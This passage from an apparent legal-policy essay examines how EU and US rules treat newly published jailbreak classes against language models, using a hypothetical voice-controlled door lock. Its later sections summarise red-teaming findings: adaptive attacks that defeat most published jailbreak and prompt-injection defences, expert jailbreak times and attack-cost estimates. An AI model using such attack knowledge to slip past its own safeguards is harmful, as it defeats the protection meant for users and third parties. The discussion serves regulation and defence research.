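In October 2025 the standards bodies took exceptional steps to catch up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how they asked the committee to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. If a draft does well in its enquiry, the bodies can also skip the formal vote and leave the comments they received for the next version. They wanted the standards available by the end of 2026.

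That was too late for the Act's original timetable, under which most of the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. In the recitals, legislators blame the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, and argue that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

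Supporters of the consensus rule consider the postponement fair, because companies should not be fined for missing a target that nobody had described. But it also shows that, under this rule, a late committee can delay the legal duty itself. Article 15 was already law, and its wording was clear enough for courts to apply, as they apply the GDPR's equally open wording. Legislators instead suspended it for 16 months, during which a provider of recruitment software has no duty under Article 15 to resist attacks of any kind, though other laws, such as the GDPR, still apply.

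The transitional rule may also discourage thorough repairs. A high-risk system that is on the market before its new date stays outside these duties until its provider significantly changes the design (systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless). Adding an input filter would probably not be a significant change, but rebuilding the system around a more resistant model might be, and would then make the system subject to the whole Act.

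The Cyber Resilience Act gives providers a second route to compliance. A high-risk system that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting those of Article 15, as far as its EU declaration of conformity covers them. The July regulation only repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible.

### A ban that does not wait for a standard

The same regulation took the opposite approach to AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not put a system on the EU market if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This applies even if the provider never intended that use. The provider must also be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

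Once researchers publish a class of jailbreaks that reliably gets an image generator to undress people, that outcome is about as foreseeable and reproducible as it could be. The ban covers only results that need no significant technical modification of the system, but a jailbreak usually needs none. Under the recital on the ban, preventive measures are adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. When someone gets around them, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, and the recital mentions open-source releases as a reason to expect less.

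No harmonised standard specifies these safeguards. For this harm, the legislators accepted an open-ended standard plus a duty to correct, much as under the availability rule. They evidently do not think a written standard is essential when the harm is serious and easy to recognise.

### What the Code means by "state of the art"

No harmonised standard exists yet for the most capable general-purpose models either. Article 55 lets their providers rely on a code of practice until one does. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code after consulting companies, academics and civil society, and it appeared on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

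The Code carries less legal weight than a standard. According to the July regulation, codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but the chapter's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

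In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out three levels of their own. Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The third level is more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art.

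The Code's definition of "state of the art" sets a higher standard than the same words do in German law. Under German law, a measure usually needs some proof in practice before it counts as state of the art, whereas the forefront of research can include a method that appeared last week. The Code's definition is closer to the nuclear standard, the state of science and technology, but omits Marburger's condition that experiments must support a new finding. It is also far higher than the "generally acknowledged" state of the art in Article 8, so the term has at least two levels within one regulatory scheme.

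This matters more for some duties than for others. Signatories promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating their models, modelling and estimating risks, and testing whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaking. The safeguards themselves only have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the measure is best practice, state of the art or something newer. A recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

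A new attack can raise the baseline for testing almost at once, because a provider that leaves a well-known jailbreak class out of its tests is hardly at the forefront. It raises the baseline for defences only if the existing ones no longer keep the risk acceptable. In that case, the recital pushes the provider towards the newest methods available, which could include a defence that has been public for 55 days. On this point the Code is stricter than the availability rule. Its drafters agreed on a procedure and left the content to research, which people don't usually expect from a rule based on consensus.

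### Would one published jailbreak class trigger the Code?

Assume that researchers publish a class that works on a signatory's model.

| Measure | When it applies | Effect of one published class |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1: safeguards that withstand jailbreaking | Always | A breach only if the safeguards as a whole are no longer robust enough |
| 1.3: reassessment of the safety framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if something materially undermines the framework | Triggered if safeguards against a systemic risk become materially weaker |
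| 7.6: update of the model report | When something materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | Triggered if the class shows that earlier tests were materially wrong |
| 3.5: outside evaluators' right to publish | When an evaluator reports a finding | Already running before publication |

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. One successful class of attack does not prove a breach, because a separate filter may still catch the dangerous output even if the model refuses less reliably than before. Measure 4.1 also requires signatories to leave a safety margin in case safeguards are circumvented. If a provider planned for a few new classes of attack a year, this one may fall within its margin.

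The framework in Measure 1.3 is a signatory's overall plan for managing systemic risk. The signatory must reassess the framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has suffered materially, for example because safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". A new wording of a known role-play attack would not meet this test, but a method that gets past both the model's training and its filters on questions about biological weapons would almost certainly meet it.

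Measure 7.6 is probably the easiest to trigger. The model report explains to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, why the risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report if new developments materially undermine the validity of its tests or otherwise suggest that its assessment is materially inaccurate. If a provider measured a 2% attack success rate and outsiders then reach 60% with a new method, its tests evidently missed something. The provider must then also repeat its full risk assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again before it proceeds.

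The provider can't defend itself by saying it never saw the paper, because the Code lists literature reviews and monitoring public forums among the ways to gather information, and it requires signatories to look through research papers for signs of serious incidents. But the word "materially" leaves a lot to the provider's judgement, and the report update is due only within "a reasonable amount of time".

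Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. Evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, but that procedure may not delay publication beyond 30 business days after the company learns of the finding. Longer delays are allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

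Thirty business days is about six weeks, so a signatory may know about a class well before day 0. The measure does not restrain researchers outside this arrangement, who may publish without warning anyone.

### American safe harbours

Several US states reward companies for following a named framework, mostly for the security of personal data. Since 2018, Ohio has given a company sued in tort over a data breach a complete defence if its written security programme reasonably conformed to a framework listed in the statute, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 standards. When a framework is revised, the company has one year to conform to the new version.

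Connecticut's 2021 law is less generous, protecting companies only from punitive damages and giving them six months to adopt a revision. Utah's law, passed the same year, offers a full defence with a useful exception. A company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result.

Under Ohio's law, a company could read a jailbreak paper, do nothing, and keep its defence as long as its programme still conformed to the framework and the framework did not mention the problem. In Utah, it would probably lose the defence if it still did nothing once somebody had worked out a remedy. Utah combines the consensus rule with something close to the availability rule, and a court does not have to decide from scratch what counts as good security.

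These statutes deal with data breaches, so they would not help the door-lock company with the injury claims. Texas passed a broader AI statute in 2025, mainly against systems that companies build for harmful purposes. A company can escape liability under it by discovering its own violation through adversarial testing. Discovering the violation through an internal review also suffices if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI. Because the statute refers to the most recent version, the legislature does not have to amend it whenever NIST revises the profile. But the profile, like the European draft, describes how to manage risks and leaves the choice of filters to the company.

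### Speed against participation

Attackers can use a new class of attack on the day it appears, while the last stages alone of the quality management standard took nearly a year. Supporters of standards usually reply, correctly, that a standard contains methods that stay valid when attacks change, and that careful providers are free to do more than it requires. The second point offers little reassurance, because a legal baseline exists for providers that would otherwise do less.

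The Code's drafters proposed emergency updates, a faster procedure for dangers that cannot wait for a regular review. The AI Act lets the AI Office encourage and facilitate revisions of codes, but the final safety chapter has no procedure for updating the Code itself. Emergency updates would suit jailbreaks quite well, because all signatories could learn on the same day that they must test for a certain class of jailbreak and restrict certain functions until they have a defence. This would preserve the advantage of notice, but it would not produce a defence where none exists, and companies that never signed the Code could ignore it.

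Speed also strengthens the second objection, that industry writes its own rules. Companies can pay employees to sit on committees for years, which most consumer groups and universities cannot afford. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has received one about the Commission's role in AI standardisation. The complainant raised questions about transparency in the standards bodies and the mix of experts on JTC 21.

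CEN-CENELEC reply that the committee has attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation, and that the enquiry stays open to everyone. But the small drafting group is made up of people who were already active, and skipping the formal vote removes the last chance to object. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that the technical boards had also paused new proposals outside the Commission's request until the enquiries were over, so an outsider who wants to propose a separate standard on a newly discovered weakness might have to wait.

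The Commission's review provides some protection against a weak standard, and the Code's definitions provide another. Under those definitions, providers' shared habits count only as best practice, and the state of the art is a higher standard. Companies therefore cannot keep the state of the art low merely by agreeing to do little, but they can still slow its progress by doing little research. The availability rule has the same weakness.

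### Protection for outdated defences

A presumption of conformity could protect a provider that keeps using a filter after researchers have shown how to get past it. This is the most damaging objection to the rule, because the law would then reward a company for ignoring a widely known weakness.

The AI Act limits the danger in several ways. The presumption of conformity extends only as far as the standard covers the requirement, and Article 15 requires security throughout the system's lifecycle. If the cybersecurity standard requires providers to retest when circumstances change, a provider that doesn't retest gets no presumption because it isn't following the standard. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard that no longer satisfies the law, and the Commission can then withdraw the standard's reference from the Official Journal. Under Article 82, an authority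 may order corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health or safety.

These answers are good, but they all rely on something other than the standard to decide. An authority that acts under Article 82 weighs the risk itself. The provider is fairly safe from a fine for its past conduct but has to change what it does from now on. This division seems sensible, because a provider that honestly followed a current standard had no warning that it should do more until the authority issued its order.

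Compensation is a separate matter, as the maker of the German water heater learned when its safety mark did not help.

### The lock company and the model's provider

Suppose the lock company licenses its language model from a large developer that has signed the Code. The two companies are then under different rules.

The lock company's assistant is probably not a high-risk system. The July regulation excludes features that serve only convenience, unless their failure would endanger health or safety, and letting in burglars plausibly would. But the product must also need an outside conformity assessment because of health or safety risks, and an ordinary home lock normally does not. Articles 8 and 15 would therefore not apply. Even if they did, they would come too late, because the duties for AI in regulated products begin in August 2028. With a launch on 10 December 2026, day 400 falls on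 14 March 2028.

If a law did apply the consensus rule to the lock, the company would comply on both dates. On day 100 no standard or code mentions the defence. By day 400 half of the comparable makers have used it for months, but the code will not name it until month 18. If only a harmonised standard counts, the company could wait another year and a half after that. The result for day 100 is defensible, but the result for day 400 is not, because the company could see what its competitors were doing and could have bought or built the same defence. The outcome could change only if an older standard for electronic locks already required the user to give a code for remote unlocking, in which case the company would have fallen short of it from the day of sale.

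The model's provider has to act sooner and find out whether the class of attacks that opens the lock also gets dangerous help out of the model. A burglary is serious for the resident, but it is not a systemic risk, which in the Code means dangers such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. Samwald and colleagues wrote the chapter for models, not for the products that other companies build with them, although signatories should consider how others will foreseeably integrate the model. If the attacks do get dangerous help out of the model, Measure 7.6 probably requires a new assessment soon after day 0, and the provider may have to strengthen its safeguards long before anyone revises the Code.

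The lock company may not benefit from this. Retraining the model to resist the whole class of attacks would make the door safer too, but a filter that looks only for biology and malicious code may satisfy the Code, and the assistant would still open the door. Article 53 of the Act requires the provider to keep its customers informed about the model's capabilities and limitations, so the lock company should at least hear of the weakness from its supplier. It would then have to decide whether to switch off voice unlocking.

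## The view that the law should set deadlines for responding

The laws discussed so far rarely set a deadline for a lock company to act after it learns of a new class of jailbreaks. The GDPR sets no date for a new risk assessment, and the EU's Code gives signatories "a reasonable amount of time" to update their reports. Supporters of the response rule would set a deadline and worry much less about how strong the safeguard has to be.

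Supporters of deadlines make the pessimistic assumption that attackers will sooner or later get past every safeguard a language model has. If that is right, a provider with the best filter on the market in January may have a useless one by June. But some providers will still notice an attack sooner than others, limit the damage faster and repair the weakness in less time. Providers can improve at all three without knowing what the next attack will look like.

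A deadline is also easier to enforce, because a court can tell whether a company acted within 30 days by comparing two dates, while it needs experts to decide whether a filter was good enough. A company that expects a deadline has a reason to prepare by setting up monitoring, remote updates and a way to switch off risky functions, because it will not have time to build them after an attack.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

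The EU has moved some way towards this rule with *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act. It covers connected hardware and software, and the manufacturer's cloud services that a product needs to work. Its recitals list smart door locks among the products that need a stricter conformity assessment. The Act probably does not cover a chatbot that people reach only through a web browser.

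Manufacturers may not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. They apply this requirement based on their own risk assessment. For new sales, this is close to the knowledge rule, because a manufacturer that cannot fix a published flaw must make it unexploitable another way or stop selling the product.

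After the sale, the manufacturer must remedy vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide free security updates throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If it has reason to believe the product no longer meets the requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it.

The Act gives exact deadlines only for reporting. A manufacturer must report to ENISA and to a national incident response team through a single platform. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that this duty began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the product rules start to apply on 11 December 2027. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, an article on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act, also sets out the deadlines for exploited vulnerabilities.

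| What the manufacturer sends | Exploited vulnerability | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware of it | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | One month after the fuller notification |

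None of these is a deadline for repair. The 14 days start only when the manufacturer has a remedy, and the early warning is often due before a patch exists. A collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would be very useful to attackers, so the authority that receives a report may delay passing it on in exceptional cases.

A jailbreak paper does not trigger the reporting duty either. Manufacturers must report a flaw once they establish that a malicious actor has used it to breach someone's security, and the recitals exempt flaws found through good-faith research. The door-lock company may report the paper voluntarily, but it has to report once it establishes that a burglar has used the jailbreak. Breaching the main duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though authorities may not fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

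### American repair deadlines

The United States has repair deadlines, though mainly for its own agencies. In November 2021 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, started a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. *BOD 22-01*, CISA's directive for civilian federal agencies, set a default deadline of two weeks for repairing a listed flaw, or six months if the flaw's identifier dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not repair a machine in time had to take it off the network.

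CISA lists a flaw only if it has an identifier in CVE (the international register of software flaws), there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and there is a clear remedy, so the deadline never starts before a remedy exists. CISA concentrated on exploited flaws because attackers had used fewer than 4% of all registered flaws. Attackers had used 42% of those exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days, so a 30-day deadline starting at disclosure would come too late for most of them.

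In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced the directive with BOD 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions that now determine urgency:

- Can outsiders reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
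- Does the attacker gain total or only partial control?

An agency then has three, 14 or 60 days to patch the flaw, or can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. If the flaw is urgent on all four counts, the agency has three days and must also check whether intruders have already got in. These deadlines bind agencies from 7 December 2026.

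It is uncertain whether agencies can meet the deadlines. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for an upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep to them.

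The payment-card industry sets its deadline by contract. Under its security standard, PCI DSS, businesses that handle card data must install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month of their release.

CISA's four questions would be useful for jailbreaks too, because most jailbreak papers aren't urgent for most products. The fix for a method that makes a recipe assistant swear can wait for the next model, but a method that lets someone unlock a front door by copying a sentence belongs in the three-day group as soon as burglars start using it.

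### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, measured how long more than a million organisations left flaws open, using internet scans that covered about a fifth of the catalogue. Half of the listed flaws were gone within 174 days of detection, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones.

Much of that gap may have causes other than deadlines. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations repair critical flaws faster anyway. Among critical flaws alone, organisations still repaired the listed ones 2.6 times faster, but among medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference. Listing a flaw also makes it public that attackers are using it, which is a good reason to repair it quickly even without a deadline.

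Comparing federal agencies with other organisations gives a better indication, because anyone can read the catalogue but only the agencies have to obey it. The agencies repaired 63% more of the listed flaws on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, the agencies repaired 53.6% on time and other organisations 34.2%. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, since agencies may differ from companies in other ways, such as having to report their progress to CISA. The agencies faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, so a deadline backed by fines might achieve more.

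Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CISA officials cited in CyberScoop, found that organisations fully repaired 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median repair time rose to 43 days. That median presumably leaves out flaws nobody finished repairing, so it is not comparable with the 174 days that Edwards found. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. His company, Qualys, contributed more than a billion repair records to the Verizon report. A deadline can change which repairs defenders do first without giving them more staff.

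These figures are only partly relevant to AI providers, because they mostly show how long organisations take to install a patch that a vendor has already written. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. Producing a fix that works will be harder than installing it, and the studies did not measure how long it takes to produce one.

### Is a jailbreak class a vulnerability?

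The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A class of jailbreaks that opens a customer's front door easily fits this definition. Under the recitals, makers of high-risk AI products should also consider "AI specific vulnerabilities", such as adversarial attacks. Jugel's presentation from the Commission's AI Office, *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, also treats resistance to such attacks as part of the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. The door assistant is probably not high-risk, but it would be strange if the same weakness counted as a vulnerability in one product and not in another.

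A jailbreak is harder to classify when a user persuades a chatbot to write something its provider forbids, because no one has broken into another person's device or account. Musser and colleagues define a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. A provider's rule against helping to make weapons could count as such a policy, but a rule against swearing hardly could. Musser and colleagues acknowledge deep uncertainty about what counts, and give the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make face recognition harder.

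The American catalogue is narrower. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires evidence that someone has run malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, or tried to, before a vulnerability can be listed. Security research and published demonstrations do not count. Even a popular jailbreak would be hard to list, because jailbreaks usually consist of ordinary language and a chatbot's customers have permission to use the chatbot. The catalogue also requires a clear remedy, which would exclude any class of attack that nobody can yet stop.

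Vulnerability databases have nevertheless recorded some jailbreaks. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes notes on security flaws, issued one in January 2025 about a way to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards and another in April about two methods that worked on chatbots from several companies. CVE lists prompt injections, including one registered in 2025 that could leak a Microsoft 365 Copilot user's data to an outsider. But Google excluded jailbreaks from the separate reward programme for AI flaws it opened in October 2025, and asked people to report them through the product instead.

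The practice is inconsistent, but a flaw is more likely to count if it lets one person harm another through the victim's own system. The door lock example meets this condition because the burglar gives orders to the resident's assistant.

A law with deadlines would also have to define what counts as one vulnerability. The jailbreak class is the sensible unit here too. If the vulnerability were that people can manipulate language models, a literal ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities might keep every language model off the market. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, comes fairly close to this conclusion for models that developers use to build security systems. He argues that their inherent weaknesses conflict with EU security duties, and that companies should not use them in some situations.

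### How to tell whether a model is repaired

The main objection to the response rule is that a change to a model, unlike a software patch, often cannot be verified. Programmers repaired Heartbleed, the encryption flaw an attacker used against Gloucester City Council, by adding a missing length check, and anyone could then confirm that the attack no longer worked. A provider that retrains its model can show that it now refuses the prompts in the paper, but a slightly different prompt may still succeed.

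A deadline can make hasty fixes more likely. A company with ten days left will be tempted to train its model on the published examples and announce that it has fixed the problem. It may also ship a filter that refuses half of its customers' legitimate commands. Musser and colleagues expect many AI developers to leave systems with known weaknesses online and reduce the risk rather than remove the flaw.

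Hasty patches can break ordinary software too. If a vendor's update causes a significant problem worse than the flaw, CISA removes the flaw from the catalogue until the vendor fixes the problem. A law for AI could similarly suspend the deadline when a provider shows that the only available repair would do more harm than the attack.

Superficial repairs are harder to deal with. An authority could have outsiders write new variants of the attack after the change, and accept the repair only if the attack success rate stayed below a certain figure. But then the law would again specify how strong a defence must be, which the response rule was supposed to avoid. The defence in the door-lock example still lets 5% of attacks through, and a deadline does not help anyone decide whether that counts as a repair or a failure. Supporters of the rule should probably concede that they need some measure of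 a repair's quality, even if it applies to only one class of attack at a time.

### Making people safe before the repair

They can also reply that the first deadline could be for switching off voice unlocking rather than repairing the model. Once the feature is off, no variant of the attack will work, and an engineer can check that it is off in a minute. The company can then take longer to repair the model.

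American practice already accepts measures short of a full repair. Under BOD 26-04, a federal agency can get a later deadline by taking a system off the internet. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for federal use, does not require a full repair once a provider has reduced a flaw's risk so that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet. Ludvigsen's proposed remedies include secondary systems around the model, which a company could often change without retraining the model.

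Switching off a function is the most reliable interim measure, but a resident with limited use of their hands may depend on voice unlocking, so requiring a code or a confirmation on the phone might be better. Monitoring is of little use for a front door, because the burglar may be inside before anyone reads the alert. Monitoring is more useful for a chatbot if the dangerous request takes many conversations to complete and the provider can suspend the account. The provider could also restrict a few sensitive subjects to customers whose identity it has checked.

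This suggests setting a short deadline for containing the danger and a longer one for repairing the model. The containment measure would stay in place until the repair had passed a test. Some experiments on repairing filters quickly are encouraging, but a legislature could set the first deadline without relying on them.

Even two deadlines would not be enough on their own. A company could sell a badly protected assistant, wait for attackers to find the weakness and then respond quickly, leaving the first victims unprotected. The Cyber Resilience Act guards against this by setting security requirements at the time of sale, and a response rule needs a similar minimum.

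### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run the model on their own computer. If researchers then find a new class of jailbreak, the developer can publish an improved version, but it cannot update, restrict or monitor the copies people have already downloaded.

This is manageable for a model inside a product. If the lock company built its assistant on a downloaded model, it controls that copy and can add a filter or switch to a newer version. The Cyber Resilience Act places the duty on the company that sells the finished product. That company must take care when choosing components, including free ones, and deal with the vulnerabilities it finds in them. It must also report these vulnerabilities to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it develops.

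By contrast, someone who wants help with a weapon and runs the model at home has no reason to install the update. That person may choose an older version with weaker safeguards, or can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The Act lets a manufacturer repair only the latest version of its software if users can move to it without extra cost. This is reasonable for customers who want to be safe, but it does nothing to stop users who intend harm.

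The Act may not apply to the developer. The European Union treats free and open-source software as on the market only if its supplier makes it available commercially, and gives lighter duties to organisations that only support such software. It is doubtful whether an open-weight model qualifies as open source if its licence restricts its use or the developer keeps the source code secret.

A deadline after publication therefore achieves very little against dangerous text from open-weight models. The developer has to judge before release what people could do with the model once its safeguards are gone, and the law would have to regulate that judgment.

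### Day 30 or day 75

A 30-day deadline that runs from publication ends two weeks before anyone proposes a defence. If the law requires a repaired model, the company cannot comply. If an interim measure is enough, the company was in breach at both break-ins, because it had a month to require a code or switch off voice unlocking and did neither.

If the deadline runs from when a fix exists, the day-45 paper gives the company until day 75, and the company is again in breach on both dates. But a paper is not yet much of a fix. The payment-card deadline runs from the release of a patch, usually by the vendor, and here the company is the vendor. If the deadline ran from the release of the company's own patch, the company could avoid it by never writing one.

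A better starting point would be the day the first comparable maker uses the defence, because the company cannot control when that happens. Two makers use the defence by day 150, so the deadline would fall no later than day 180.

| Start of the 30-day clock | Deadline | Day 100 | Day 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the attack, with interim measures allowed | Day 30 | Breach | Breach |
| Publication of the defence | Day 75 | Breach | Breach |
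| First use by a comparable maker | Day 180 at the latest | Probably no breach | Breach |

The best arrangement would combine the first and last rows, requiring the company to contain the danger within 30 days of publication and repair the model within 30 days of a comparable maker's use of the defence. A day 75 deadline for the repair would push the company to install a defence that nobody had tried in a real product. For containment, 30 days is if anything too long, and three days would be enough after the first burglary.

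The Cyber Resilience Act would give an odder result. If the launch was on 10 December 2026, the Act's product rules begin on day 306. On day 100 the company has only reporting duties, including an early warning within 24 hours of learning that intruders used the flaw. On day 400 the result depends on when the particular assistant reached the market. If it did so after day 306, the company sold it with an exploitable weakness that had been public for ten months, and was in breach from the start. An older assistant remains outside the repair duty unless the company has substantially modified it since the rules began.

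## Whether a working defence exists when an attack is published

A deadline for repairing a model helps only if somebody knows how to repair it, and the other four rules also depend on whether somebody does. If providers can already buy or build a good defence when researchers publish an attack, the knowledge, availability and weighing rules will usually lead to the same conclusion, that the door-lock company should have had it. When no such defence exists, the knowledge rule still raises the baseline, the availability rule requires only restrictions on the assistant, and courts and standards committees have little to base their decisions on.

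Two published findings about whether working defences exist seem to conflict, but both can be true because the tests differed. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a ranking of their safeguards in July 2026, based on tests with known attack methods. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, maintains that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack and that defences against each one already exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that the Institute's testers, who were free to invent new attacks, had broken every system they tried.

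### How to measure a safeguard

The attack success rate depends heavily on what the tester counts as a success. A chatbot may agree to a request and then supply nothing useful, or refuse at first and then give complete instructions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report on FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a reply as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist for that request.

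An average success rate can also hide a method that works reliably. A 2% rate could mean that every method works occasionally by luck, or that one method in fifty works every time. The second case is much worse, because attackers will share that method. Testers therefore look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most harmful requests in a field. Timm and colleagues set the threshold at 75% of requests.

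Another measure is the time or money an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute counts hours of expert work. Timm and colleagues estimate dollars, roughly as

cost = price per attempt × methods tried before one works × attempts per method.

FAR.AI's estimate is for an attacker who limits spending by trying each method on 8 requests and testing only the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimate is higher if the methods that work are near-copies of one another, because they then exploit the same weakness. This attacker has FAR.AI's own tools, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

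Neither measure shows how much the protection hinders legitimate users. A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. Scale Labs, which runs another public ranking, therefore reports a score for wrongly refused requests next to its risk score. Providers also have to account for the expense and delay that a filter adds, because it is usually a model itself and has to read every message.

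### Why a defence can pass its test and fail in use

A filter trained on a hundred examples of an attack learns what they have in common, which may be the method or only its typical wording and length. The provider can't easily tell which, and testing the filter on more examples from the same collection won't reveal it. An attacker can find out quickly by using the same method with different wording.

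Attackers also have an advantage because they act after the defence is in place. They can send a request, see how the system responds and revise the request. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that a second language model can do the revising without access to the target's internals.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used three kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

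Two of those defences are meant to keep the model on its user's real task. They let through as little as 1% of a standard collection of injections, but the automated search got past both more than 95% of the time. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that another team examined eight prompt-injection defences and got past all of them.

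The tests behind these results were somewhat harsher than real conditions. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also tested each defence alone, although large providers combine several. Someone who copies a prompt from the internet is a far weaker attacker. But once a skilled person has adapted an attack to a defence and posted it, anyone can use it.

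The door-lock company should therefore not give the day-45 paper too much weight. A fall from 60% to 5% on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how the defence will perform against someone deliberately trying to defeat it. The 40% chance that the well-informed engineer gave it in the weighing example now looks too high.

### How much expert effort it takes

The best commercial systems have nevertheless become much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than 7 hours, and the expert had to develop a new attack.

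A court would see these two failures quite differently. The first provider had left a published weakness unfixed, much as Gloucester City Council did with Heartbleed. The second had apparently defended against the published methods well enough that only an unpublished one worked. Only the first provider would have breached a duty to defend against known attacks.

Progress has varied by subject, though. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Providers sometimes build a filter for one subject and rely on the model's training for the rest. Some subjects are also easier to block without annoying honest users. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers routinely look for flaws in software.

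The Institute found that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Its testers think the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into building and testing it. If so, a rich company with a weak safeguard will find it hard to argue that nobody could have done better.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

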